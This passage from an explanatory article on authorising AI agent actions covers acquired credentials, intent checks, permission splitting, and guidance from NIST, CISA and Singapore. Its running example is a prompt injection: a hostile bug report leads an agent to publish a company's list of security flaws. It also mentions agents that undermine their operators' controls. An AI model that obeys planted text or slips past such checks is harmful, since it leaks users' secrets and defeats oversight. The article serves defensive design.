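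The request system compares the submission with that record and accepts it once. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

For Maria's agent, this would mean Maria has to confirm each reply before it appears. That would prevent the leak if the confirmation showed the full text and she read it, which is realistic for ten replies a week. Machines can check far more actions than she can, and NIST points to AuthZEN, a specification that gives services a standard way to consult an outside decision point. But a machine check that looks at the same fields every time finds nothing new, even if it runs 8,640 times.

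### Authority that an agent acquires

During a task, an agent can also gain access that nobody considered at the start. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when an agent obtains a server, an account, a credential or another agent. In its example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The order, price and delivery receipt are all correct, but the provider delivers the computer with an administrator credential attached.

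The purchase passes every check, yet the agent now has far more authority than the task permits. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor limited to transaction records can't soundly decide such cases, because identical records can lead to different results. The two replies to bug reports pose a similar problem.

The amount an agent spends is a poor measure of its authority. An agent limited to one active worker could enrol four free ones under four names. A credential may also keep working after its purchase is refunded.

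Their system handles each acquisition in six steps.

1. The agent proposes to acquire something.
2. The system reserves the money or other allowance it will use.
3. It sends the order to the provider.
4. It puts whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. It asks the provider what the new resource can actually do.
6. It activates the resource only if the result, combined with everything the task already holds, stays within the original limits.

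The agent receives a reference, never the raw credential. The reference works only through a broker, which rechecks each later use. If a provider offers no way, either directly or through a gateway, to keep the credential from the agent, the system won't activate the resource.

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 prepared sequences containing 810 events in total. The rules accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separate checker gave the same results, and also rejected all 89 records that the researchers had tampered with. Zhu and Wang then linked the rules to MCP and to Docker, software that runs programs in containers. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised container start.

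These results show that the rules behave as designed on cases the designers chose, but not how often real agents acquire too much authority or how many useful tasks the rules would block. Tests with components of the Codex and Gemini programs used fixed local calls, so no model was choosing what to acquire. The paper's eight safety proofs also assume, among other things, that every acquisition goes through the broker and that the system reads the provider's settings correctly. Both authors work at universities and at Accentrust, a company.

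The system would not check whether Maria wanted the computer, so if a hostile text led her agent to rent a permitted machine at a permitted price, the rental would go through.

### Checking the purpose

The third position is that a company must also check what a request is for. NIST raised the possibility when it asked, in its concept paper, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Otsuka and colleagues list checking intent among the unsolved gaps and argue that more engineering alone won't close it.

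The main objection is that nobody can verify intent reliably. Maria never wrote down everything she wanted, so a request can't be checked against a complete statement of her wishes. Asking the agent for its purpose doesn't help much, because the misled model would write the explanation. For report 512, it could truthfully answer that it was responding to the reporter's question. A second model that reviews the request may read the same hostile text and make the same mistake.

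One option is to have software check a testable fact instead of intent. Maria's company could accept only replies made up of a standard sentence and a version number. The enforcement point could check that format without any information about what Maria wanted, and it would block the list of flaws. But the agent could no longer write a helpful answer, which may have been the reason for using a language model.

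Another defense is to separate access to private data from the ability to publish. Zhu and Wang's limits can express this as a rule that no agent may hold both permissions. For Maria, one agent would read the code changes and pass on only the numbers of the fixed reports. A second would write the replies without access to the file of flaws. The author of report 512 could still make the second agent write something foolish, but that agent would have no secrets to reveal. This design depends on a narrow channel between the agents, because free text would let secrets through.

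A third reply is to accept that judging intent is unreliable and to limit the consequences of errors. If a reviewing model can refuse requests but never grant them, its mistakes can't give the agent more authority. Even an imperfect check can stop most dangerous commands. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of them in Anthropic's test.

Its false alarms can create a lot of work, though. Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 consequential requests a day, two of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 89% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others. It would catch just under two harmful requests a day and stop about 200 legitimate ones. If people have to sort through those 200, approval fatigue returns. Such a reviewer works best on a small group of actions that the company can't undo, after fixed rules have dealt with the rest.

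The objection therefore holds for intent in general but is weaker for particular tasks. A company can't test whether an agent is doing what Maria meant, but it can often find a narrower condition that any legitimate version of the task would meet. Writing these conditions takes effort, which limits how many tasks the company can cover.

### What NIST and other agencies have issued

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026) launched a programme under the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the guidelines the programme will produce as voluntary.

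The concept paper came from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. It lists SP 800-207 among the guidelines the project will apply to agents that help office staff, analyse security information, or develop and deploy software. The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, which is consistent with the 2020 tenets, as they don't apply to anonymous public users. This scope excludes a hard case that NIST describes, in which a company may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer because they share a login.

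More than 600 responses to the paper helped shape ten principles for agent identity systems, which NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The principles cover consumer as well as company use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter should document its actions.

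The principles go further than the 2020 tenets by separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining that separation with delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. These measures would stop the reply to report 512 only if someone had already written a rule about what replies may contain. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

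The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says that the centre has released a summary of the comments and is now reviewing feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre plans to publish a practice guide with example systems and build details.

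NIST (2026) announced on 15 September that it had finalized more detailed guidelines on protecting access tokens, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that they cover signing keys, token lifetimes, revocation and logging. The guidelines cite an attack in which intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. A forged token with a genuine signature looks valid to an enforcement point, so every later check depends on the security of that key. The guidelines mainly concern tokens signed with public-key cryptography and leave out the static API keys that many agents still use.

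NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they address agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. Their main audience is developers of advanced models rather than companies like Maria's. The practices also don't neatly cover an agent that obeys a planted sentence, because it did receive an instruction, though from the wrong person. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed.

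In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published an addendum on securing AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that the addendum treats identity spoofing as a threat and includes authentication controls. These controls help against impostors, but the agent that replied to report 512 was genuine.
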